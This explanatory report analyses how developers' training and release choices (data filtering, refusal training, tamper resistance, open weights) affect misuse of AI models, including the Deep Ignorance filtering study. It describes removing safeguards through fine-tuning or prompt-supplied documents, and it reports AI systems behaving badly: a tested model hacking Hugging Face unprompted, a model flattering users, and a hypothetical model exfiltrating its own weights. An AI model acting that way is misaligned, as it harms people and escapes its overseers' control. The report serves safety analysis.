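# How Much the Misuse of AI Models Depends on Choices Made in Training

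## How a model is trained, released and misused

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a computer program that a company trains by running it on a huge number of examples and adjusting it until its outputs improve. The trained model can draft a contract, write software or explain a diagnosis to a patient. Misuse is using a model with the intent to cause harm, or in a way that breaks the law. Researchers worry about fraud, blackmail, fake sexual images of real people, computer break-ins, and help with biological or chemical weapons.

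The developer of a model is the company that trains it. Before anyone outside the company uses the model, the developer decides what it learns from, which requests it refuses, how hard those refusals are to remove, and whether people can download it or only use it through a service. Each of these development choices may change how often people later use the model to do harm. The size of the effect is harder to determine, because a lot has to happen between the developer's choice and a harm such as somebody losing their savings, and other people control much of what happens in between.

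Suppose a man wants to cheat pensioners by sending them letters that seem to come from their bank. He writes badly, so he wants a model to write persuasive letters for him. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, cites real scammers who imitated executives with AI-made voices or video and got companies to transfer millions. The letter scheme is less serious, but it goes through the same stages as a worse case would.

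### From raw text to a finished model

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers. The model is a network of simple processing units, and each number, called a weight, sets the strength of one connection between two units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model makes a mistake. Because developers don't write the model's knowledge in by hand, the file has no line about fraud that they could delete. To get a different model, they have to change what it learns from or train it further.

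Developers first collect data from across the internet, then remove duplicates, private details and, if they choose, text that contains dangerous knowledge. Removing dangerous text is called data filtering, and it is the first of the four choices considered here.

The model next goes through pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which it learns from the whole collection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer decides how large the model is and how much data and computing to use, and those decisions largely determine what the model will be able to do. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that developers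 may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no consistent way of responding to requests. Its training data includes many letters, among them appeals, reminders and sales pitches, so it can already write the kind of letter a fraudster needs, even though no one at the company had fraud in mind.

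Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as good answers to questions. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer has the model produce answers and rewards the better ones, often based on human ratings. Refusal training, the second choice, is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It requires deciding which requests count as harmful and how readily the model should decline doubtful ones. Developers also write trick requests and train the model to resist them.

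Anyone who holds a model's weights can also fine-tune it, and can use fine-tuning to undo the effects of post-training. Changing the weights or internal workings of an open-weight model to alter its behaviour is called tampering. The third choice is whether to build safeguards that resist tampering, for example by simulating it during training or by trying to erase a body of knowledge from the finished model. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. If so, tamper resistance is a matter of how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard.

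### Letting people use it

Developers usually release a model inside a larger system, with a chat window, web access and often a filter that checks the model's inputs and outputs. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-5 is one of the models that OpenAI has run inside it. When a model learns in post-training to refuse certain requests, that behavior is part of its weights. A filter is separate software and works only while whoever runs the system keeps it on.

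The fourth choice is whether to publish the weights. This is a release decision rather than a training decision, because publishing the weights does not change them. If two companies trained identical models and only one published its weights, any difference in later misuse would not be due to training.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven grades of access to a model. At the most restricted end, nobody outside the company can use the model. In the next grades, people can use it through an app, other software can send it requests through an interface called an API, or customers can fine-tune it on the company's servers. All of these are closed models. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. A few developers also publish the training data and code, which is closer to what programmers mean by open source.

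A company can still monitor and withdraw a closed model after release. According to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), Anthropic screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or weapons work and can shut down accounts. It could do neither for a model that people had downloaded. Casper and colleagues describe two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. In August 2025 it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which reached more than 3 million downloads a month, and OpenAI had no way to recall those copies. Websites that host models can delete them, which deters casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere.

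The same sources also describe significant benefits of publishing a model's weights. Researchers can examine an open-weight model directly, people with little money can adapt it to their own language or trade, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines.

A closed model does not always stay closed. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request, and that somebody leaked it online within a week. Tamper resistance therefore has some value even to developers who don't plan to publish their models, though it has far more to those who do.

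### The chain from a choice to a harm

Two groups of writers have broken misuse into steps. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe a "Misuse Chain" in which an actor gathers the necessary capabilities, the misuse does harm, and society responds. Bernardi and colleagues use five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and then come the wider effects. Both schemes serve people who are deciding where to intervene. For judging a developer's choices they are a little coarse at the front end, since neither makes separate steps of what a model can do and what it will agree to do. Data filtering aims at the one and refusal training at the other. Splitting them gives a chain of five links:

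1. a person with a harmful aim;
2. a model that has the capability the aim calls for;
3. a model that complies with the request;
4. a deployer whose checks do not stop it (the deployer is the organisation that puts the model into service for users, and may or may not be the developer);
5. a world in which the output does damage.

An attempt succeeds only if every link holds. Links 2 and 3 must also hold in the same model, because the fraudster needs one that both complies with the request and writes usable text. If a model fails at either, the fraudster can look for another.

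Data filtering acts on link 2. If it works, the model lacks the knowledge to help anyone with the task, however they phrase the request. This is nearly hopeless for the letters, because a developer would have to remove most persuasive writing from the training data, and few people would want the resulting model. Filtering is more promising where the harm depends on specialised knowledge that most users never need, such as parts of virology.

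Refusal training acts on link 3, and its effect depends largely on how much the fraudster reveals. If he asks for a letter that impersonates a bank in order to obtain account details, the request itself gives the model grounds to refuse. If he asks for a warm, slightly urgent note from a savings bank to its older customers, his request is the same as one from an honest clerk in the bank's marketing department. Because the model has only the wording to go on, a refusal strict enough to stop him would also stop the clerk. Anderljung and Hazell call this general difficulty the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, in which restrictions on what a model can do, or on who may use it, can reduce honest use more than misuse.

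Safeguards against tampering are meant only to preserve the existing barrier at link 2 or link 3 after someone obtains the weights and starts changing them. If the model would have written the letter without any tampering, there is no barrier to preserve.

The decision whether to publish a model's weights mainly affects link 4. The deployer of a closed model can notice patterns across requests, such as a new account asking for four hundred versions of the same letter from a bank. A fraudster can run an open-weight model on his own computer, which makes him the deployer, and he can remove any checks that came with the download. Anderljung and Hazell mention that early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights, came with a safety filter that users could turn off with trivial effort. Publishing the weights also weakens links 2 and 3 as barriers, because it lets people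 retrain the model. It may even affect link 1, since a would-be fraudster has more reason to hesitate if a provider can trace a letter to his account and give the record to the police under a warrant.

Otherwise the developer has no control over the two ends of the chain. The fraudster brings his own intentions, and he needs things that no model supplies, such as names and addresses, stationery that looks right and a bank account to receive the money. His letters then have to deceive people. Bernardi and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. Most of the defences they list don't involve AI, such as training staff to spot these messages, hiding their contact details and letting very few of them open sensitive files. Banks can add a similar defence at link 5 by telephoning customers before releasing large transfers.

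### Who controls which link

The developer and deployer of a model are often the same company, as with OpenAI and ChatGPT, but they are also often separate. For example, a firm might build a letter-writing service for small businesses on a model it rents through an API. The developer then controls the weights, the firm controls the accounts, the instructions it gives the model and any extra filter, and the customer controls what he asks for and what he does with the answer. This division of control changes if the developer publishes the weights.

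| Link | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim | The fraudster | The fraudster |
| Capability | The developer | The developer at first, then anyone who retrains a copy |
| Compliance | The developer, and the deployer through its instructions | The developer at first, then anyone who retrains a copy |
| Checks in use | The deployer | Whoever runs the copy, possibly the fraudster |
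| Damage | Recipients, banks, police | Recipients, banks, police |

The right-hand column can involve many more people than the table shows. One person downloads a model, a second fine-tunes it, and a third merges it with another model and posts the result, often in different countries. Casper and colleagues observe that dividing the work this way makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm.

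People disagree about how much of this chain the developer is responsible for. In a 2024 draft guideline on misuse, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology focused on a model's first developer, reasoning that developers contribute most to a model's availability, capabilities and safeguards. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open models, objected that the guideline should cover the other parties too. Judging by the table above, the draft is right about the starting position in both columns, but its case is weaker for what happens to an open-weight model a year later.

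### Harm without a misuser

A model can do harm even when no person has a harmful aim, but that harm is not misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, sorts cases of harm by who, if anyone, is the adversary. In misuse, the adversary is the user. In a mistake, there is no adversary, and the model causes harm without any sign in its workings that harm would follow. In what the plan calls misalignment, the adversary is the AI itself, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. A fourth group covers harms that arise from interactions among many people and systems and that no single one of them could have prevented.

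Letters can go wrong in each of the first three ways. The fraudster's letter is misuse. If a charity's clerk asks for an honest appeal and the model invents a tax refund for donors, that is an accident. If the charity sets a model to raise money unsupervised, and it starts sending donors claims it has the information to recognise as false, the model is acting on its own. This last kind of failure has already happened outside the laboratory. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling it to, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). Such a hack may look the same to the victim as an ordinary criminal's, but training the model to refuse malicious requests could hardly have prevented it, because nobody made one.

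Misuse is not always easy to separate from other kinds of harm. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned model that recruits a human criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company. Their definition of misuse also requires that the harm go against the developer's intent, which fits badly when someone retrains an open-weight model specifically to write fraudulent letters and a customer uses it for that. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which covers this case and excludes harm caused by mere incompetence. They concede that people will dispute what counts as harmful, and keep to examples that most would accept.

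Another reason to distinguish misuse from models acting on their own is that a remedy for one can worsen the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that for future systems with general, human-like intelligence, many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think that in principle some techniques need not. In the example of the letters, a model that does exactly what its user wants is more useful to the fraudster as well as to the charity's clerk, unless its developer has also trained it to disobey some users.

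## What it means for misuse to depend on a training choice

The effect of a training choice on misuse is the misuse that occurs with the choice minus the misuse that would have occurred without it, all else equal. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse fraudulent requests, and over the next year criminals still get 370 fraudulent letters out of AI models. To tell whether the training did any good, one would also have to know how many letters they would have got if the company had skipped the refusal training and changed nothing else. If they would have got 580, the training prevented 210 letters.

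Statisticians call the two quantities potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman proposed the idea in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended it to situations where nobody has run an experiment. Paul Holland, in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, used Rubin's account to criticise what other writers had said about causation. The company either trained its model to refuse or it didn't, so only one of the two outcomes happens and someone has to estimate the other.

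A training choice has an effect only relative to an alternative, so anyone measuring the effect has to say which alternative they mean. Refusal training will seem to have a larger effect when compared with training only for helpfulness than with training for slightly milder refusals. "All else equal" means holding the developer's other choices fixed, such as the model's size, but not how people respond. If refusals lead a fraudster to switch to a rival's model, that switch is a consequence of the training choice and counts as part of its effect.

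### What a misuse rate counts

A model's misuse rate can mean several things. Suppose a letter-writing service has 20,000 users and receives a million requests a month. A hundred of the users are fraudsters, who make 1,000 attempts to get a fraudulent letter. The model complies with 400 of these attempts, and 80 of the fraudsters get at least one letter. The misuse rate is 0.04% of requests, 0.4% of users or 40% of malicious attempts. None of these rates measures how much money the victims lost.

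The rates can also move in different directions. If honest requests increase enough to double the total number of requests, the rate per request halves, but pensioners are no safer. If the fraudsters start sending each request in several versions and keeping the one that works, the rate per attempt may fall even though they get as many letters as before. Total harm matters most in the end, but it is also the hardest to count.

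Even "attempt" needs a definition. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sketches how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk low. It defines an attempt as a whole project in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A compliance rate from a typical test counts single requests, and one such project can include many of them.

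### A formula for misuse

The chain of links from a harmful aim to a harm can be turned into a rough formula:

harm = attempts × probability of compliance × usefulness of the answer × probability of harm

Clymer and colleagues grade the usefulness of answers from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. Suppose the fraudsters make 1,000 attempts, the model complies with 40%, the average answer scores 0.5 on this scale, and a fully useful letter has a 2% chance of costing somebody their savings. The expected number of victims is four. If refusal training cuts compliance to 10% and nothing else changes, that number falls to one.

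Training a model to refuse usually changes more than how often it complies. A fraudster who disguises his request to get past a refusal may receive a vaguer, less useful letter. Strict refusals may also discourage some people from trying.

The formula also multiplies averages, although some misusers are much more likely than others to do harm. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attempts come from casual misusers, each with a 1% chance of doing harm, and 100 come from determined criminals, each with a 20% chance. If the model helps everyone, the expected number of harms is 29, with 9 from the casual misusers and 20 from the criminals. A safeguard that stops every casual misuser and no criminals reduces successful requests by 90% but harm by only 31%. A large fall in compliance is therefore weak evidence of a large fall in harm without information about who is being refused.

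### When refused users go elsewhere

The formula so far leaves out other models. In practice, some of the people the model refuses will go to another model or tool, which is called displacement. Suppose criminals make 1,000 malicious attempts, and the developer can train the model to comply with 40% of them (choice A) or 10% (choice B). Suppose also that half of the refused attempts move to another model, which complies with 60% of those.

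| | Choice A | Choice B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The model complies | 400 | 100 |
| The model refuses | 600 | 900 |
| Refused attempts that move to the other model | 300 | 450 |
| The other model complies | 180 | 270 |
| Total that succeed | 580 | 370 |

The stricter training cuts compliance at the model by 75%, but it cuts the total by only 36%.

Let *c* be the share of attempts the model complies with, *m* the share of refused attempts that move to the other model, and *q* the share of those that the other model complies with. The share of attempts that succeed somewhere is then *c* + (1 − *c*) × *m* × *q*. Here *m* × *q* is 0.3, so each extra refusal prevents 0.7 successes on average. The total would fall by the full 75% if nobody moved, and the developer's choice would not affect it if everybody moved to a model that never refused.

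The example assumes that half of the people move, but the actual share is an empirical question. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, say that one company's safeguards would make no difference only if bad actors knew that a riskier model existed and could switch to it with little friction. Williams and colleagues consider both conditions questionable. A person may stick with the famous model he already uses, and moving from a closed model to an open-weight one can take computing power and skill.

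Their remaining condition is that using two risky models together gives no extra benefit. They think this is unlikely, because models with different strengths can do more harm in combination. The table leaves out any such benefit, since it treats the other model only as a substitute. If a criminal gains by using both, a refusal by one of them prevents more than the table suggests.

### Trying again

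A fraudster can also reword a refused request and send it again. If each try were independent, his chance of at least one success in *n* tries would be 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ, where *c* is the model's compliance rate. With ten tries, a compliance rate of 10% would give him a 65% chance of success, and a rate of 40% would give him more than 99%. A fourfold gap in compliance on a test would therefore shrink to a gap of about 1.5 times among people who try ten times. If everyone in the displacement example made ten tries at the first model before moving on, the totals would be 996 under choice A and 756 under choice B, a cut of 24% instead of 36%.

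Real tries are not independent. A model that refuses a request today will probably refuse the same wording tomorrow. If it always answers one request in ten and never answers the other nine, trying each request ten times leaves the success rate at 10%. But people also learn from refusals and read about other people's tricks, so a later try may be more likely to succeed than the first. The true rate depends on how people vary their requests, which a test with one try per request cannot measure.

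Retries matter less when the misuser needs many different answers. If a project requires five separate pieces of help and the misuser gets ten independent tries at each, the chance of getting all five is about 97% at the 40% compliance rate and about 12% at the 10% rate, so the stricter training regains most of its benefit. Refusals should therefore be more effective against long technical projects than against a single letter. Clymer and colleagues likewise find it difficult to argue that safeguards are sufficient when a few requests can cause significant harm.

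They treat a refusal as a cost in time. Their formula for yearly risk is

R = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to invest. The integral is the average chance of success across all those people. Safeguards lower it by making each level of success take longer to reach. Someone who needs answers to 20 requests and gets through two a day would finish in ten days. If he needs another 15 days to get around the refusals, he reaches on day 25 the chance of success he would otherwise have had on day 10, and by then many people will have given up.

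The same formula can be used to calculate both uplift and the effect of safeguards. Clymer and colleagues calculate uplift as R with the safeguarded model minus R with no AI assistant. The effect of the safeguards is R with the safeguarded model minus R with the same model without safeguards. An AI model can provide considerable uplift even if its safeguards prevent a great deal of harm. Clymer and colleagues call their mathematical model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also holds the number of attempts fixed, so it leaves out any effect safeguards have by deterring people from trying.

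### Marginal risk

Because of displacement, the effect of a choice depends on what other models and tools people can turn to. Much of the policy debate discusses this as marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as the extent to which they increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. This is the same counterfactual difference, applied to the decision to publish a model's weights.

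A report published the same year by the NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, uses nearly the same definition and adds conditions. It counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with public weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies or lesser AI models, and greater than the risk from weights that are already public. The agency wanted to avoid rules that treat open-weight models more strictly than equally risky alternatives. It also warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

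Kapoor and colleagues propose that analysts estimate marginal risk by specifying the threat, describing the existing risk and defences, and then asking what open-weight models add. Analysts should also consider how easily defences could adapt, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this procedure and found six incomplete. They stress that these studies may still be right but do not, on their own, show an increase in risk.

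In their own trial analyses, they judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images, because people can retrain an open image model to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use the result far more easily than Photoshop. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024, well before a model under test at OpenAI hacked another company unprompted, and needs to be reassessed.

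Comparisons of this kind are still uncommon. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, says that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones.

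The main objection to marginal risk is that the baseline rises with every release. If each new model adds 5% to the existing risk, no single release looks alarming, but after fifteen releases the total has slightly more than doubled. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which one they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. It warns especially about open-weight releases, because nobody can withdraw them.

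One remedy is to fix a limit in advance. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that companies or regulators must first establish a stable level of tolerable risk and then compare marginal risk with it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is less sure. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says that fixed standards are clear and consistent but could disadvantage developers whose rivals take fewer precautions, while a moving baseline may allow "risk creep".

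Some companies use the moving baseline in their safety policies. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six developers referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI remained more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy allowed something similar, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small.

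The displacement example suggests why such reasoning can go wrong even when each company's arithmetic is correct. Under choice A, 580 attempts succeed. If only the first developer cuts its compliance rate to 10%, the total falls by 210. If only the other developer cuts its rate, from 60% to 10%, the total falls by 150. If both do so, the total falls to 145, a reduction of 435, which is more than the two separate reductions combined. Each company sees a modest benefit from its own safeguards because the people its model refuses can turn to the other company's model. Google DeepMind makes a similar point in its September 2025 policy, which states that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

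Another objection to marginal risk is moral. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. Learning that another laboratory is equally careless would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. That seems right as an objection to using marginal risk as an excuse, but marginal risk is still the correct measure of what a choice changes, even though a developer can estimate it accurately and be wrong to take comfort from it.

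### What can be measured instead

No one can observe all the terms in the formula, let alone what they would have been if the developer had chosen differently. Researchers therefore rely on proxy measures, which stand in for real misuse. The table lists these measures by how much of the path to harm they leave out, from most to least.

| Proxy measure | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
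| Test score | Whether the model has dangerous knowledge or skill | Whether it would help, and whether a person could use the help |
| Compliance rate | How often the model carries out harmful requests in a test | Retries, the quality of the answers, displacement |
| Cost of removing a safeguard | The time, data or money an attacker needs | How many people would pay it, and how many get a finished copy free |
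| Uplift | How much better people do at a task with the model | How many people would try, and what stops them outside the study |
| Recorded incidents | Misuse that took place | Cases nobody noticed, and what would have happened under another choice |

Test scores are the easiest evidence to obtain, but a model that answers questions better than an expert may still not enable a novice to do an expert's work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that leading models score about 52% on a test of practical virology on which human experts score about 22%. But it describes the evidence on how much models add to biological risk as ambiguous and uneven, varying with the stage of the task.

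A compliance rate is closer to misuse because it measures what the model does when somebody asks. The cost of removing a safeguard is closer still because it also accounts for people who keep trying, and Clymer and colleagues use it this way. Tse and colleagues point out, though, that a skilled team can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and post the altered model for ordinary users to download. Even if removal costs the team $10,000, the next thousand users may then pay nothing.

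Uplift is the only measure in the table that includes a comparison. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* rates trials with experts as the most relevant to risk among the indicators it reviews, but notes that they are not standardised. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, uplift studies typically compare a model with internet search. A misuser today can also turn to other models, so a large gain over search may overstate what the tested model adds. To measure the effect of a training choice directly, a trial would have to give one group a model trained with that choice and another group a version trained without it.

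Recorded incidents come last because a completed fraud has passed through every step in the chain. They are still poor evidence of how much a training choice mattered. A police file may show that a fraudster used a certain model, but not whether he would have done just as well with a stricter version or a different model.

### Experiments on models and on society

Researchers can run experiments to test how a training choice affects a model's behavior. They train two models that differ only in that choice and give both the same requests. This lets them compare both outcomes for every request, whereas a drug trial can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Some uncertainty remains because two runs of the same training recipe produce slightly different models by chance, so a careful study trains several of each kind. Such studies mostly use small models because the largest are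 so expensive to build, and the results may not hold at full size.

To measure how the same pair of models affects fraud across society, researchers would need two societies, each with one version and no contact with the other. The nearest practical substitute is for a company to assign its accounts at random to the strict or the lax version. That would show how the two versions respond to real users, but a fraudster with a strict account could open another or get his letter from someone with a lax one. The strict accounts would then show less misuse partly because some of it had moved to the lax ones, so the gap between the groups would be larger than the reduction the company could achieve by giving everyone the strict version. With an open-weight model, even random assignment is impossible, since anyone can download either version.

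Comparing models from different companies cannot isolate the effect of a training choice on either model behaviour or society, because the models also differ in training data, size and post-training, and nobody has assigned users to them at random. A model known for rarely refusing requests will attract fraudsters, while a very popular one may turn up in more police reports because more people use it. Williams and colleagues add that outsiders cannot always tell from a model's behaviour which safeguards its developer has put in place. If one company's model complies with 10% of harmful requests and another's with 40%, the difference is useful for choosing between them, but it does not show whether a training choice caused it, or which one.

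## Removing dangerous material from the training data

Several research groups have isolated the effect of data filtering by training models from scratch on the same collection of text, with one subject removed for some models but not others. These studies measured what the models could do, but none tracked whether people did less damage with the filtered models.

### How a filter works

Pretraining uses hundreds of millions of documents. People could not read them all, and having a large AI model do so would be very expensive, so developers check every document quickly and then look more closely at any that seem suspicious. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built a filter of this kind for *Deep Ignorance* (2025) to keep a model ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. The team came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the UK government's AI Security Institute and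 the University of Oxford.

The quick check used a word list. An AI model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on sensitive subjects, and a program searched for those terms in every document in the training collection. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms, so they passed this check and stayed in.

A word list cannot distinguish a hospital leaflet about flu from a paper on how a flu virus might spread more easily, since both may contain "pathogen" and other listed terms. The team therefore used a classifier, a small model that sorts documents into categories, to check the documents the word list flagged. They trained it on 198,184 examples, including sensitive and ordinary biology texts that experts had labelled. The classifier estimates the probability that each flagged document is dangerous, and the developer decides how high that probability must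 be for the document to be removed. A lower threshold removes more dangerous papers, but also more harmless documents such as the leaflet.

The developer then has to train a model on what is left, because filtering the data cannot change a model that has already learned from it. A developer who was going to train a new model anyway needs little extra computing. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their collection in about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips, and they estimate that the classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training.

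### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

The alternative to filtering is to train the model on everything and then use post-training to suppress part of what it learned. Refusal training and circuit breaking both do this. O'Brien and colleagues chose circuit breaking as their main comparison because it had been the hardest method to undo in earlier tests. Circuit breaking trains a model so that dangerous subject matter disrupts its internal activity, while harmless subject matter leaves that activity unchanged. The model then does roughly as badly on questions about dangerous biology as if it had never been trained on the subject.

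Fine-tuning a model to suppress dangerous knowledge may leave that knowledge in the weights. Earlier research suggested that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" of new behaviour over abilities that remain. If so, someone could recover the suppressed knowledge by disturbing the wrapper, which may take only a few training examples. Teaching a model a subject it never learned takes more work, because someone has to find the material and train the model thoroughly on it.

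In one experiment, the team fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology. The models with circuit breaking soon began answering the dangerous questions again, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The Wikipedia text could hardly have taught the models with circuit breaking the answers, so they must have had the knowledge all along. A firm that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore accidentally remove a post-training safeguard.

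### The same model with and without the dangerous text

The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion came from general web text, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with more instructions and specialist material. The filtered models were trained on some documents twice so that the total amount of text was the same for every model.

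The team compared two strengths of filter. The "Strong Filter" used only the word list and removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from the final stage. The "Weak Filter" was identical in the main stage, but in the final stage the flagged documents were also run through the classifier, and only 4.96% of all documents were removed. The classifier classified almost half of the flagged documents as harmless. Keeping them does not seem to have made the filter less effective, since a shorter account of the work, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, calls the Weak Filter the most effective setup.

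O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but tend to go with dangerous expertise. One question asks which viral vectors carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. But always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and the unfiltered model scored only about 50% after training. The team therefore dropped the questions that other AI models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version of 1,076 questions, in which they show the model each option separately and measure the probability it assigns to each one.

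On the harder version, the filtered models scored at about chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking lowered scores slightly further. Neither method noticeably damaged general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. The filtered models also kept their knowledge of school and college biology, which is more surprising given how much the filter removed.

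The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of sensitive scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. Other researchers had undone earlier safeguards of this type within a few hundred steps, and often far fewer. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. The table compares filtering with circuit breaking.

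| What the team tried | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple-choice questions | Lower scores than the unfiltered model | Slightly lower still |
| Questions without the options side by side | About chance | Slightly above filtering |
| Worked examples placed in the prompt | Some resistance | More resistance |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | No change | Fails quickly |
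| Fine-tuning on sensitive text | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Much less resistant |
| The answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Resists |
| Fine-tuning and the answer supplied together | Fails | Fails |

The two methods fail against different attacks, so the team also combined them. Models with both resisted worked examples in the prompt and direct interference with their internal activity better than models with only a filter, and resisted the other attacks about as well.

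O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false information, which they thought might work better than just removing the sensitive papers, but it did not work. They had an AI model rewrite those papers with errors in them and added the results to the training data. Models trained on this material were slightly slower to learn the correct information, but their scores on the dangerous questions often went up. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better on the test. This is a reason for some caution about the main results too, since they were measured with the same kind of question.

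The models are another reason for caution, because they were not trained as chatbots, they were weaker than other open-weight models of their size, and nobody tested whether they could help a person carry out a laboratory task. The team also points out that a determined person might achieve more than its own attacks did.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Each attack of ten thousand fine-tuning steps took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, compared with roughly 2,900 for running the filter. O'Brien and colleagues say that a person who can manage a hundred steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly manage several thousand more. If there is a barrier, it is finding the right text to train on.

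The creators of the WMDP tests and accompanying documents reported spending more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues infer from this that a good dataset for retraining a filtered model could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable help from experts. A collection of dangerous material might be even harder to assemble than the fairly harmless one they used. They acknowledge that nobody knows how well a cheaper, worse dataset would work. As with removing refusals, only the first person to do the work has to bear the cost.

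How much a filter protects should therefore depend on how scarce the removed material is. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on genomes instead of ordinary text. Its developers deliberately left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned the version with 7 billion weights on viral sequences of the excluded kind and designed tests for three abilities: modelling viral sequences beyond those in the new training data, predicting what a mutation does, and predicting how virulent a virus is.

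Separate tests make sense here because a model could relearn what viral genomes look like without learning which ones make people ill. Leaving viral genomes out of Evo 2's training data kept the model from learning them in pretraining, but someone who wants to undo the exclusion does not face the data problem that O'Brien and colleagues describe. Scientists routinely publish viral genomes so that others can track outbreaks and develop vaccines.

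### Handing the model the missing page

A misuser may not need to retrain a filtered model, because he can paste a document into the prompt or give the model a search tool to find one. To test how filtered models behave when they have such a document, O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write a question about each of 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. An expert could answer the questions from memory, and a layman could answer them easily by reading the abstract.

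The filtered models performed well when the prompt included the abstract, because they could read and reason about biology and lacked only the facts it supplied. Models with circuit breaking did badly even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts their handling of the whole subject, including information in the prompt. No model resisted the combination of fine-tuning and a supplied abstract.

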